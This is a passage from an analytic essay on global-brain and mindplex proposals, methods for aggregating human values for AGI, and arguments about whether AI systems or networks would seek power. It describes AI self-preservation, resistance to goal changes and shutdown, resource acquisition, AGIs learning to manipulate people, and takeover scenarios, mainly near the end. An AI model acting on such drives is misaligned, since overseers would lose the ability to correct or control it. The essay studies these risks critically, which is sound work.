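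He also thinks the most likely builder of a Steward is a power bloc pursuing its own interests. A good Steward would require either more rational and ethical politics or a small, well-meaning group that built it first, perhaps scientists from several countries or a team within the United Nations. This reasoning is partly circular, because the Mindplex is supposed to give the world better institutions, but a world without them is unlikely to build a good Mindplex. Goertzel can only hope that a rich, capable and broad-minded group will come along.

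Goertzel acknowledges a deeper difficulty in the 2003 paper, where he calls it "in ways a frightening idea" that people would be parts of a greater mind with "its own goals, feelings and ambitions". He replies that people are too complex to serve as neurons, and that belonging to a mindplex need not be more oppressive than belonging to a social group. This may reassure people who fear for their independence, but it doesn't address what the greater mind would do. A network like Heylighen's appeals partly because of the hope that it would have no unified will, and so no plan against its members. A mindplex could have such a plan, because it has a powerful control system at the collective level. If its goals were bad, people would face a single superhuman agent that already ran their means of communication.

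Goertzel proposed "Voluntary Joyous Growth" as the goal of the Global Brain Mindplex, meaning an increase in happiness, choice, and the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Choice therefore has to be weighed against the other two values. When two beings want incompatible things, the principle gives priority to the choice that leads to more happiness and growth overall. A vast collective mind might judge that its own choices nearly always do so, and could then overrule people while following the principle exactly. Goertzel says that he would never act against his own species, but also that a legacy of voluntary joyous growth matters more than whether humanity lasts for millions of years. This is a much weaker value claim than Heylighen's, because the network's highest goal is a principle that might justify acting against the people in it.

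### The mindplex in later work

Montes and Goertzel (2020), in *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, keep the idea of awareness at both levels. They add that builders should consider ethics and value alignment while engineering the mindplex. They also want AI to run on distributed ledgers such as blockchains, which are records that many computers keep jointly. This might make it harder for one power bloc to take over, since no single owner could quietly rewrite the record, but it would not determine what the collective mind wants.

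By *The Consciousness Explosion* (2024), Goertzel had adopted a strong version of the emergence claim. He writes that early AGI systems will interact with groups of people and with narrower AI programs to form a global brain, and that this global brain, rather than any individual AGI, will become superintelligent. He compares the mind of present-day society, very roughly, to that of a small child who cannot yet follow concrete logic and has never been exposed to language. He also returns to the old worry about capture, accusing large technology companies and some governments of pushing towards a Singularity that they control.

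The book also describes the mindplex differently, as a collection of minds that can connect much more closely than human beings can. Two of them might put thoughts directly into each other, lend each other copies of themselves, adopt each other's goals for a while, or fuse and later separate. The emphasis has moved from a permanent collective will to the connections between members, which partly eases the worry about the greater mind's ambitions. But ordinary people can do none of these things, so they will have to change to become full members of such a mindplex, and Goertzel thinks they will. He argues that a machine takeover looks quite different if people are slowly becoming the machines and feel that they are turning into a new kind of humanity.

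### Connecting brains

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, offer a more detailed account of how people might merge, first with machines and then with each other. They base it on the connection between the two halves of the human brain, which consists of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Cutting this connection can produce two separate minds in one head, each with its own knowledge and preferences. Sotala and Valpola infer that joining two brains with enough connections would produce one mind, and they think this would take at least millions. The implant they cite for controlling a robotic hand by thought had 96 electrodes, so even a million connections would mean about ten thousand times as many. They regard the increase as a matter of scaling up existing techniques.

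If an economist and a physicist partly merged their minds, they might notice a link between their subjects that neither could have seen alone, because neither knew which part of their own knowledge to explain. Merging could also make each member's interests the same as the group's, which would solve the free-rider problem that Heylighen wanted to solve through conformity.

But a direct connection would probably leave only one stream of conscious attention, creating a larger single mind rather than a mindplex. To preserve separate streams, Sotala and Valpola propose an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that works like the cortex. They believe that most of the cortex runs variations of one general procedure, because parts of it can learn tasks normally handled by others. When experimenters rerouted nerves from a young animal's eyes to the region that normally handles hearing,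 that region began to process vision. If the exocortex followed the same procedure, it could learn to work with the brain over months or years. People could then connect their exocortices and think together while each kept a separate stream of attention.

Sotala and Valpola admit that they leave out most of the engineering. They also foresee reasons people might refuse to merge. A merged mind would expose its members' secrets, including those other people had entrusted to them. Two people might discover only after merging that they had wanted different things, and an enemy might design a flawed mind for a group to absorb.

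Competition could weaken this reluctance. Once the exocortex had taken over most of an ageing person's mind, that mind could run as software, and an employer could pay to copy it. Copies of a worker who was a tenth of a per cent better than any rival, and who did not mind being copied, might then fill a whole profession. If merging also gave minds an advantage, those that cared little about remaining separate would multiply. Sotala and Valpola think a large part of humanity could end up indifferent to personal identity. This matters for the value claim because a network of merged people might start with human values and gradually come to have whatever values helped minds get copied.

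### Waiting for people to catch up

Merging would be of limited use if machines kept improving much faster than people could. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes that a self-improving AI advance in steps and raise humans to its level before taking the next one. At each step, it would devise a test to compare its intelligence with that of humans, then find ways to enhance them with drugs, implants or other changes to the nervous system. The AI would treat this enhancement as part of its own upgrade. Cortese argues that the danger is one agent being far more intelligent than the others, and that if everyone advances together, nobody is superintelligent except in comparison with the past.

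Cortese also objects to Friendly AI on moral grounds. He thinks it is wrong to let any single agent decide humanity's fate or to fix the values of a mind that can change itself. His plan is supposed to avoid the need for a goal that survives repeated self-improvement. However, the AI would still have to preserve the goal of waiting for people, which may be simpler than human benevolence. If it dropped that goal at the fifth step, people would stop catching up.

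Cortese grants that machines could change more easily than people. An AI can rewrite its own code, while every improvement to a human brain requires new medical technology, and changing a brain too fast might break the continuity between a person's earlier and later self. Suppose an AI could redesign itself in a day but waited a year each time for people to adapt. Ten redesigns would take about ten years instead of ten days, and a rival that didn't wait would finish while everyone else was still on the first. To let people keep up, Cortese proposes gradual uploading, which would replace the biological brain piece by piece with a simulation until people could change themselves as easily as an AI can.

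### How much of the hybrid would be human

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis considers merging pointless because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant, and the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AGI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who favours enhancing people, agrees that connecting brains to computers would let them keep pace for only a couple more decades. Chalmers (2014) similarly argues in *Mind Uploading* that people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, perhaps by replacing parts of the brain over time.

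One reply is that the added part could itself be human in the sense that matters. Sotala and Valpola's exocortex would work like a cortex and grow together with a particular person's brain, so that person's character might spread into it and survive there. This is more plausible than with an ordinary AI system attached to the brain, which might change the person in unexpected ways. But this approach limits designers to machines that think somewhat like people, and their rivals would not have that limit.

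Another reply is that a small part can direct a large one. The hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature, weighs a few grams in a brain of well over a kilogram. People might likewise supply the goals in a hybrid that was nearly all machine. But the hypothalamus can do this because the rest of the brain evolved to respond to its signals. Somebody would have to build machines that responded to people in the same way and kept doing so as they improved.

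The difference in speed can at least be estimated. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, which is ten letters a second at five letters a word, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in other skilled activities, which suggests that the brain, not the fingers, sets the limit.

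If so, a better connection to the brain may not help much. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) used implanted electrodes to decode a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute. By the typist's measure, this is about 5 bits a second before allowing for errors. In 2025 the implant company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second, but in sheep. Its researchers played sounds to the sheep and worked out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. This measures how much the device can read, which may be far more than a person can decide to say.

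Eight billion people at 10 bits a second would together send 80 billion bits, or 10 gigabytes, every second. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, announced in 2024, each have 18 links for exchanging data with other chips, and each link carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. A single link could carry five times as much as all of humanity could say, type or otherwise express. On this measure de Garis is right by a wide margin, since a large data centre contains many thousands of such chips.

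The sum includes only people's output, though. Zheng and Meister estimate that each person's senses gather about a billion bits a second, so the total input for eight billion people would be a hundred million times larger than the 10 gigabytes. If a network could access this input directly, people would be an immense source of data about the world. That probably wouldn't make them indispensable, because cameras and microphones can supply much of the same data, and most of what the eyes receive never affects anything a person does.

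Counting bits also ignores their importance. Much of the chips' traffic consists of intermediate results that nobody will look at, while one bit from a person can approve or stop an operation. If all eight billion people voted yes or no on whether to permit the next step in AI, as Goertzel's Steward would require, their votes would total one gigabyte, which the same link could carry in a fiftieth of a second. Those votes could govern the whole system if the machines obeyed them.

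## Goertzel and Pitt's proposal to tie an AGI to the global brain

Even if machines obeyed people's votes, a yes or no on each new step would teach them very little about what people want. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) look for a richer connection between people and machines. They think nobody can guarantee that an advanced AGI will be friendly to humans, so they propose nine measures that should improve the odds. Two of these use the Global Brain. The fifth is to link the AGI tightly to it, and the sixth is to use it to help people with opposed views reach agreement, so that the AGI has a coherent set of values to learn.

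Unlike Heylighen, who dismissed standalone AI, Goertzel and Pitt were trying to build an AGI. They expect it to have abilities the Global Brain lacks, and they want the Global Brain to help raise it.

### Two channels for human values

Goertzel and Pitt propose the link partly to make the AGI smarter. It could search the web, query specialized sources such as map databases, and combine the results with what else it knew. It could also learn language by playing characters in online games. Goertzel and Pitt cite work by Jeff Orkin and Deb Roy, who recorded what players did and said in a virtual restaurant, hoping to connect words with the situations in which people use them.

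The first channel for values works in the same way. An AGI that controlled characters in many virtual worlds could get ethical feedback from a wide variety of people. If it played a shopkeeper and overcharged a newcomer, some players might laugh, others might complain, and one might warn the newcomer away. After thousands of such episodes, the AGI would have a fair idea of what people consider cheating. Any one player's quirks would also matter less among thousands of players.

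The AGI would still need to know whose reactions to trust. Goertzel and Pitt suggest giving more weight to characters that other players accept, though they admit that acceptance is hard to measure. Signs of it might include how often others seek out a character again, or how often they help the AGI reach its goals. The larger problem is that these signs reflect popularity, so a charming swindler would score well on both. An AGI that learned to maximize the second sign would become good at getting people to do what it wanted, which would be dangerous if its goals were bad.

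The second channel shapes the AGI's goals. Goertzel and Pitt favour an AGI with a few explicit top-level goals from which it derives the rest. People would use social media, Wikipedia and similar systems to work out a consensus about human values, and the AGI's builders would draw on it when setting the top-level goals. Brain scans might one day help identify those values, but for now researchers could ask people questions, record their reactions to real and imagined dilemmas, or bring them together in structured discussions. The closest precedent in the paper is from 2007, when the New Zealand Police invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki before presenting a draft to parliament.

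An AGI could learn good manners through the first channel without acquiring good aims. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the second channel, and on whether people with very different values can reach a consensus.

### Extrapolating, aggregating and blending

Yudkowsky had already proposed, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), that a machine should find the consensus. He argues that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be, as far as those improved wishes agreed. In one of his examples, Fred decides to murder Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow someday. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, so it leaves it out of Fred's volition.

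In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel retells the story with a marriage. Fred decides to marry Susie, supposedly because she is smart and sexy, but really because she reminds him of his mother. The AI predicts that a wiser Fred would be disgusted, and concludes that he does not want to marry her. The reasoning is the same as before, but few people would accept a machine's authority to overrule them like this. Goertzel also doubts that there is one wiser Fred to consult. Fred could develop in many directions depending on what happens to him, and the AI would have to choose how to average the results. Goertzel also thinks that outgrowing one's illusions is part of being human, so an AI that did it for Fred would deprive him of that.

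His alternative, coherent aggregated volition, starts from the goals and beliefs people already have. A program would search for a single set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, close on average to what people hold, and well supported by evidence. The 2012 paper compares the two methods using Bob, who longs to kill all Martians but aspires to nonviolence. Both methods would discard the longing, Yudkowsky's because Bob aspires to lose it, and Goertzel's because few people share it and it fits badly with the rest of what humanity values. But if most people wanted to kill Martians, the wish might well survive Goertzel's method, and he acknowledges that it would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's would.

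It also leaves many choices open, including what kind of average to use. For example, imagine that three people's views lie on a line from 0 to 1, with two at 0 and one at 1. The compromise with the smallest total distance from all three is 0, so the majority gets everything. Squaring the distances before adding them moves the best compromise to one third, which gives the minority weight in proportion to its numbers. Raising the distances to higher and higher powers moves it towards one half, where the dissenter counts as much as the other two together. Choosing the power is therefore a political decision about how much weight minorities get. Goertzel lists the power among the method's free parameters and expects people to argue about such settings.

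By 2012, he and Pitt had renamed the idea coherent blended volition, because "aggregated" made people think of an average. They take the notion of a blend from cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who study how people create new concepts by combining selected parts of old ones. A blend of people's values would combine the essentials of each view into a new, compact and harmonious whole. Everyone involved would have to agree that it kept enough of the essence of their own view.

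Suppose farmers want to plough a meadow and herders want to graze it. An average would give each group half the meadow, which might be too little for either. A blend might let the farmers grow a crop in summer and the herders graze the stubble in winter, when their animals would manure the soil. Both groups would keep what they needed most, through an arrangement neither had asked for.

Goertzel and Pitt want people to do the blending themselves, over the Internet. They argue that programmers could implement Yudkowsky's extrapolation in many ways, and that choosing among them would require subtle human judgments anyway. They see no strong reason to expect humanity's extrapolated wishes to converge or, if they did, to reflect needs that people would recognize as their own. They also think tools for deep discussion would be easier to build soon than software that could extrapolate a person's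 wishes.

These are good reasons to distrust the extrapolating machine, but blending has similar difficulties. Someone must decide who takes part, how to frame the questions and when to stop. Some values may also be impossible to blend, since a person who thinks a practice is murder can't keep the essence of that view in a compromise that permits it. Above all, people can agree on something terrible. A blend from 1800 might have kept slavery, especially if no slaves took part. Yudkowsky's method aims to correct such errors by working out what people would want if they knew better. Blending can correct them only if people change their minds and repeat the process, and the AGI still accepts the new answer.

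### Bringing opponents together

Goertzel and Pitt recognize that the Internet of 2012 was poorly suited to this work. It helped people find others like themselves, such as the three hundred people in the world who wanted to converse in predicate logic, but people who form such cliques tend to avoid those with radically different views. Popular services also encouraged brief exchanges. Twitter then allowed only 140 characters, which people arguing there often agreed was too few. Search engines and feeds added to the problem by showing users material that suited their existing beliefs.

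Goertzel and Pitt take a better model from Adam Kahane's book *Solving Tough Problems*, which describes a method that helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully. Opponents imagine several possible futures together in great detail. They form emotional bonds as they work, and discussing concrete situations helps them get past abstract slogans. Sometimes they arrive at ideas that nobody with only one of the viewpoints would have had. Goertzel and Pitt want to do this worldwide, through long exchanges about difficult subjects between people who would not normally meet. They admit that building and popularizing tools for this in time to guide the first powerful AGIs would be a significant challenge.

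A good human moderator can keep a heated mailing list civil, and Goertzel and Pitt suggest that an AGI might do the same on a larger scale. It might also run a version of the Delphi method, in which experts submit opinions anonymously, a facilitator summarizes them, and the experts respond in further rounds. For routine political decisions, it could consult profiles of people's beliefs and ask the people themselves when an issue was contentious.

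This partly undoes the division of labour that made blending attractive. An AGI that summarizes the arguments, picks the participants and decides which issues are contentious strongly influences the outcome. If the discussion is about the AGI's own goals, it helps to write its own instructions. Goertzel's earlier plan for a mindplex had the same weakness, since the central mind would supply many of the ideas people used to judge it. A separate and much simpler moderator would be safer, if it could do the job well enough.

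### The concession

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge a limit to their proposal. They believe that unless somebody restricts the development of such systems, self-improving AGIs will ultimately become vastly more intelligent than "any system possessing humans as a significant component". But they respect the power of the Global Brain, and suspect that an AGI's early development may go quite differently if it is tightly linked to the network.

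Goertzel and Pitt expect AGIs to eventually leave behind every network in which people matter much, so they concede that the long-run superintelligence will not be the global brain itself. Heylighen allowed that people might become less necessary to the superintelligent network, but he still expected the network to be the superintelligence. AGIs as advanced as Goertzel and Pitt expect would also no longer depend on people to think for them. Their remaining claim is that an AGI that learned its values from many people while it was weak would be more likely to treat people well when it was strong.

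The claim is plausible for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse the pill. But while the link to the Global Brain can supply good goals, something else has to preserve them and still leave the AGI open to correction by people much less intelligent than itself. Giving the AGI a goal of continuing to consult people might achieve this, but it would have to keep that goal even after it stopped learning anything useful from their answers.

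The early stages might also be short. A reader who shared the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that the nine measures would work in a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in intelligence. He also doubted they would work if there were already far more hardware than the first AGI needed. He thought they might work if the leap came some time after the first AGIs. The fifth measure could even shorten the time available, because it would give the AGI people's knowledge along with their values, and the AGI would surpass them sooner if that knowledge sped up its growth.

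Another reader proposed storing the goals outside the AGI, in a shared ledger like Bitcoin's. Nobody could change the highest goal, and changing a lower one would require reputation points that a community awarded for good conduct. This would make it harder for a hacker or a dishonest owner to alter the goals, but it would restrain the AGI itself only as long as the AGI kept reading its goals from the ledger.

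### Gathering values in practice

Goertzel and Pitt wrote before software could summarize an argument well. Large language models made this possible, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used them to build a mediator, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

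In a typical session, five people privately write short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces revised statements, and the participants vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

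The machine was tested in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Participants preferred the machine's revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time, and in a further experiment, people ranked revisions higher when the machine had seen their criticisms than when it had not.

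Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 and an evenly split group scores 0. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When 372 other people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change.

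This last comparison supports Goertzel and Pitt's view that people need more than exposure to each other's opinions. It does not test Kahane's method, because nobody in either condition held a conversation. Participants dealt only with the machine, which spared them social pressure but gave them no chance to form the bonds that Kahane's method relies on. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes a related objection, that AI should strengthen human relationships in democratic participation. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, which examines the Habermas Machine in detail, it is still an open question whether people need such relationships to accept an agreement in the long term and carry it out.

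It is also unclear from the experiments whether the machine blends views or averages them. Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and statement into numbers and placed it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing. They found that 96 per cent of group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after criticism. These weights suggest that the machine treats minorities fairly, but a measurement along one line can't detect a new idea like the shared meadow. The participants' preference for the revisions is better evidence of blending, because it suggests the new wording kept more of what mattered to them.

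To test the method on a more typical public, the team recruited 200 people representative of the UK population for three weekly sessions on nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The team found no sign that bias in the machine's statements had caused the changes. However, the sessions did not include the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear, and the machine does not check facts, so its statement may repeat a false belief that everyone in a group shares.

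People may also behave differently when the outcome matters. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that the machine relies on participants being sincere, and that people who use it repeatedly may learn to misstate their views to shift the result. Participants in a paid online study had little reason to do this, but governments, companies and religions would have a strong incentive if the consensus were to set the goals of a powerful AGI.

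The Habermas Machine only produces statements, but another project used public values to train a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues report an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to propose rules for an AI's behaviour and vote on each other's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a language model to follow it. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. Compared with a model trained on Anthropic's version, the model trained on the public's constitution did equally well on language and mathematics tests and showed less bias across nine social categories.

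Goertzel and Pitt's second channel can therefore work for a language model, at least in this simple form. But the method selects values that people already share and sets aside the statements on which groups disagree. It also relies on short statements and votes, much like the brief exchanges Goertzel and Pitt complained about. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* finds that such platforms may miss the reasoning behind people's views, which a blend would need.

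OpenAI took a different approach in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers from an AI and comparing their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. Such a survey can show where a company's rules depart from public opinion, but the company still decides what to change, whereas Goertzel and Pitt's plan would require each person to accept the blend.

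The people who ran these systems kept control of all of them. Developers could retrain any model that learned the wrong values, and none of the models redesigned itself after training. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether an AGI would keep the public's values after becoming more capable than the public. A closer test would let a system modify itself repeatedly after learning people's values, then check whether it still sought and followed their advice when doing so made its task harder. Even a good result would be limited evidence about a much more capable system.

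### Human participation in Goertzel's 2026 plan

Goertzel now works on Hyperon, a successor to OpenCog that he wants to run on a worldwide network of computers with no central owner. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he argues that an AGI doesn't need to share all human values, but that it must never destroy or gravely harm humanity and should be disposed to help. Human values thus play a smaller role than in 2012, when a blended volition was supposed to guide the AGI's top-level goals. He now discusses human participation mainly in terms of who governs the network.

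He still uses the idea of blending when he claims that a decentralized network's objective is, by construction, "some blend of its participants". He concludes that this objective will be closer to the general welfare than a company's pursuit of profit or a state's pursuit of power. This is a much looser sense of "blend" than in coherent blended volition, which required people to examine each other's views and accept the result. A network's behaviour can combine its participants' influence without any of them endorsing it. The participants also include machines and their owners, while many people the network affects may take no part in it.

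Goertzel concedes that the richest participants can distort an open network, and that a few large holders can take control if votes depend on how much of the network's currency someone holds. He proposes to weight votes by reputation, spread participation widely and set constitutional limits on what the collective may do. He hopes this will produce a "constitutional collective", but calls the capture of its governance an unsolved engineering problem.

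In his plan, participation is also meant to guard against misuse. As more people and machines contribute, the network should improve faster, so anyone who copied part of it for harmful purposes would fall behind. This gives people a place in the network as long as their contributions make it smarter, but if machines come to contribute nearly everything, the network could keep its lead without people.

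In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026), Goertzel adds a technical defence against such copying. The network would split its most valuable reasoning methods into encrypted pieces on many computers, which would have to cooperate to use them. Ordinary tasks would run locally. A task that might lead to catastrophe would need approval from a broad group of computers and a governance review that includes human review. Goertzel points out that the scheme would not stop an authorized group from misusing the network, and would fail if an attacker could fake enough members to form such a group.

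He also says that the plan still needs working human governance "during the AGI-to-ASI transition period", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This gives people a definite role only while machines are becoming superintelligent, which is close to the limit he and Pitt set in 2012. For the longer run, he relies on a goal system designed to preserve Hyperon's goals through repeated self-modification. If that system failed after the transition, human reviewers could correct the network only if it still allowed corrections.

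## Veitas and Weinbaum's world of many minds, and whether a network would seek power

Goertzel wants Hyperon to keep its goals while it rewrites itself. Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum, of the Global Brain Institute, doubt that a growing mind could or should do this. They imagine a future where many kinds of intelligence live side by side and neither the members nor the whole has a final goal. Yudkowsky worried about a powerful agent that gathers resources for its own purposes. A network with no final goal may also come to seek power, even if its members don't agree on what the power is for.

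### A World of Views

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) treat the Singularity as a long process in which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology, beginning when people first made tools about 2.5 million years ago. They describe society as a network of agents. An agent is anything with some autonomy, intentions and identity, such as a person, a self-driving car, a company or a city. In their view, interactions between agents shape society much more than what each agent is made of.

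Each agent has a worldview, which includes its beliefs and values. Veitas and Weinbaum hope that worldviews will become modular and open. A community could then adopt its neighbours' way of settling disputes without adopting their religion, and rivals could still deal with each other. People and machines would form "virtual states" around shared worldviews instead of territory. They could belong to several at once and leave easily. Someone who wanted to send astronauts to Mars would contribute their own money or skill, since no government would fund the project with taxes.

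They recommend this arrangement partly because it seems safer. Like Heylighen, they worry about failures that cascade through a tightly connected world. They take their remedy from the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls a thing "antifragile" if it gains from shocks. Life as a whole is antifragile because evolution runs many small experiments. A species that fails does little harm to the whole, while one that succeeds passes its adaptations on to many descendants. Similarly, the crew of a large ship lost without a map should send small boats in several directions instead of sailing the whole ship towards their best guess.

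This is a good argument against entrusting the world to one superintelligence with a fixed plan, because any mistake in the plan would affect everyone. But the argument works only if failed experiments do limited damage. Veitas and Weinbaum themselves warn that a person of modest means could develop a lethal biological agent, and an experiment of that kind might be disastrous for everyone.

Their best example of governance without a centre is open-source software. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 about half of the world's web servers ran it. However, a software project can fail without hurting anybody, and its members rarely have to restrain someone who refuses to cooperate.

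The value claim also changes. Heylighen's network was supposed to take its goals from people, but in a World of Views values come from every agent, including the machines, and the governance system imposes none. Veitas and Weinbaum give protecting the weak from the powerful as an example of a norm it would not set. They concede that they are not promising a peaceful and safe world for every individual, only that intelligence will continue to expand. They also don't claim that the network would depend on people, who could take part but would not be needed. Anyone who cares mainly about human safety therefore has little reason to want this future, unless a network of many minds is harmless for some other reason.

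### Intelligence before goals

Weinbaum and Veitas provide the theory behind this vision in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). They start by criticizing a standard definition of intelligence from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition assumes that the agent, its environment and its goal already exist, and Weinbaum and Veitas ask how these came about. A universal goal would not avoid this problem, because any step towards some outcomes is a step away from others. A mind with a goal therefore already has a partial view of the world, and some earlier process must have formed that view.

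They call this process open-ended intelligence. Their main example is evolution, which produced flying animals although nobody had set flight as a problem. They describe it using the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's concept of individuation, the process by which individual things come into being. For example, when two people argue, either may change their mind, and the argument may end in understanding or in a fight. If they agree, they have a shared position that they will support together in future, and the pair has itself started to become an individual.

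The same thing can happen in a network. Some agents affect each other more than they affect outsiders, and habit strengthens the links between them, much as people in a multilingual crowd drift towards those they can understand. This gives the group a boundary. Its internal processes may come to depend on each other in a loop, so that the group sustains itself, and it can then become a member of a larger group. Values form during this process. For example, traders in a large market may start with very different prices for the same good, but as information spreads, the prices converge on one that guides all the traders, although none of them chose it.

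Weinbaum and Veitas suggest measuring this intelligence by combining integration, which is how strongly the members' states depend on each other, with operational complexity, which is how many different states the group can take. Coordination needs both. A crowd of strangers has plenty of complexity but little integration, while soldiers marching in step have the reverse. But they do not specify how to combine the two, so their measure can't yet rank real systems.

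Weinbaum and Veitas also concede that a group that keeps itself going will "tend to resist further changes". Its identity is a set of variables that it keeps within certain limits, as a body does with its temperature. They add that most real things have fluid identities, which change a little at a time until not much of the original remains. A club that replaced a tenth of its members and one of its rules every year would have a fluid identity, but it might still fight hard against a takeover in any given year. What such a group protects will slowly change, but the group may be just as determined to protect it.

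### The basic AI drives

The opposing argument starts from a single agent with a goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that even an AI with a harmless goal will be driven to protect itself and gain resources unless something explicitly counteracts those drives.

An AI with the goal of mapping the ocean floor has a reason to acquire more ships and computers, because they would let it map more of the floor. It has a reason to protect itself, because it could map nothing if somebody switched it off. It also has a reason to refuse a different goal, because the floor would then go unmapped. It would have these reasons even if it didn't value resources, survival or a fixed goal for their own sake.

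Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to turn their goals into a utility function, a way of scoring outcomes that makes preferences consistent. Inconsistent preferences can waste resources. For example, a traveller who would always pay to go from Paris to Rome, from Rome to Madrid and from Madrid back to Paris could spend all their money on fares and end up where they started.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) restates the danger as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Both theses concern an agent that keeps its final goal long enough to make acquiring the means to achieve it worthwhile.

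In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's later book of that name, Goertzel (2015) uses the idea of open-ended intelligence against this argument. He complains that a "wide range" of goals could mean 90 per cent of them or 1 per cent. He compares Bostrom to a dog who supposes that superintelligent dogs will mainly want meat, sex and running around in fields. He also argues that real AGIs will not be random picks from all possible minds, because people will build and teach them. He expects AGIs to outgrow their first goals, much as children become interested in fundamentally different things as they develop. He quotes Weinbaum, who goes further and argues that competence and goals develop together and cannot seriously be separated.

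The complaint about numbers is fair, and later work gives it some support. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

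But Goertzel's point about real AGIs partly undermines his own argument. People want machines to cure diseases, win wars, make money and build things, and nearly all of these take energy and materials. An AGI that starts from human purposes may therefore be more likely to seek resources than one with a random goal.

Goertzel also argues that competition would favour AGIs that don't try to preserve themselves. A system that can create any successor it likes has more designs to choose from than one whose successors must continue its identity or keep its utility function, so it will probably produce a stronger successor. This is a good objection to the idea that self-preservation and fixed goals must win. However, the winners in Goertzel's scenario are the systems that care only about creating the most powerful successors. The ocean mapper would eventually finish its task, but a line of systems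 like that would have no reason to stop. Goertzel replies that he doesn't expect such a simple competition among AGIs. If so, people would be safer because there was little competition, not because the AGIs lacked fixed goals.

### Three blocs and one vote

Goertzel writes that the dangers no longer seem so large if intelligence is open-ended. This suggests an argument that a network of many minds would have no drive for power, because such a drive comes from a stable goal that power would serve, and the network has no such goal.

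Suppose such a network consists of three equal blocs of people and machines and can pursue one of three projects. Project A would greatly extend human life, B would settle Mars and C would restore the earth's wilderness.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Blocs 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. The network has no consistent preferences even though every bloc does, and whichever project it pursues, two thirds of it would prefer another.

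Now suppose the blocs vote on whether to double the network's supply of energy and computing power. All three projects need both, so the motion passes unanimously. Instrumental convergence applies to blocs within a network as it does to separate agents, even if the blocs disagree about everything else. They would probably also agree to protect the network from being switched off. But they would not agree to preserve its current goal, because two of the three always want to change it. An incoherent network could therefore have some of Omohundro's drives without the others.

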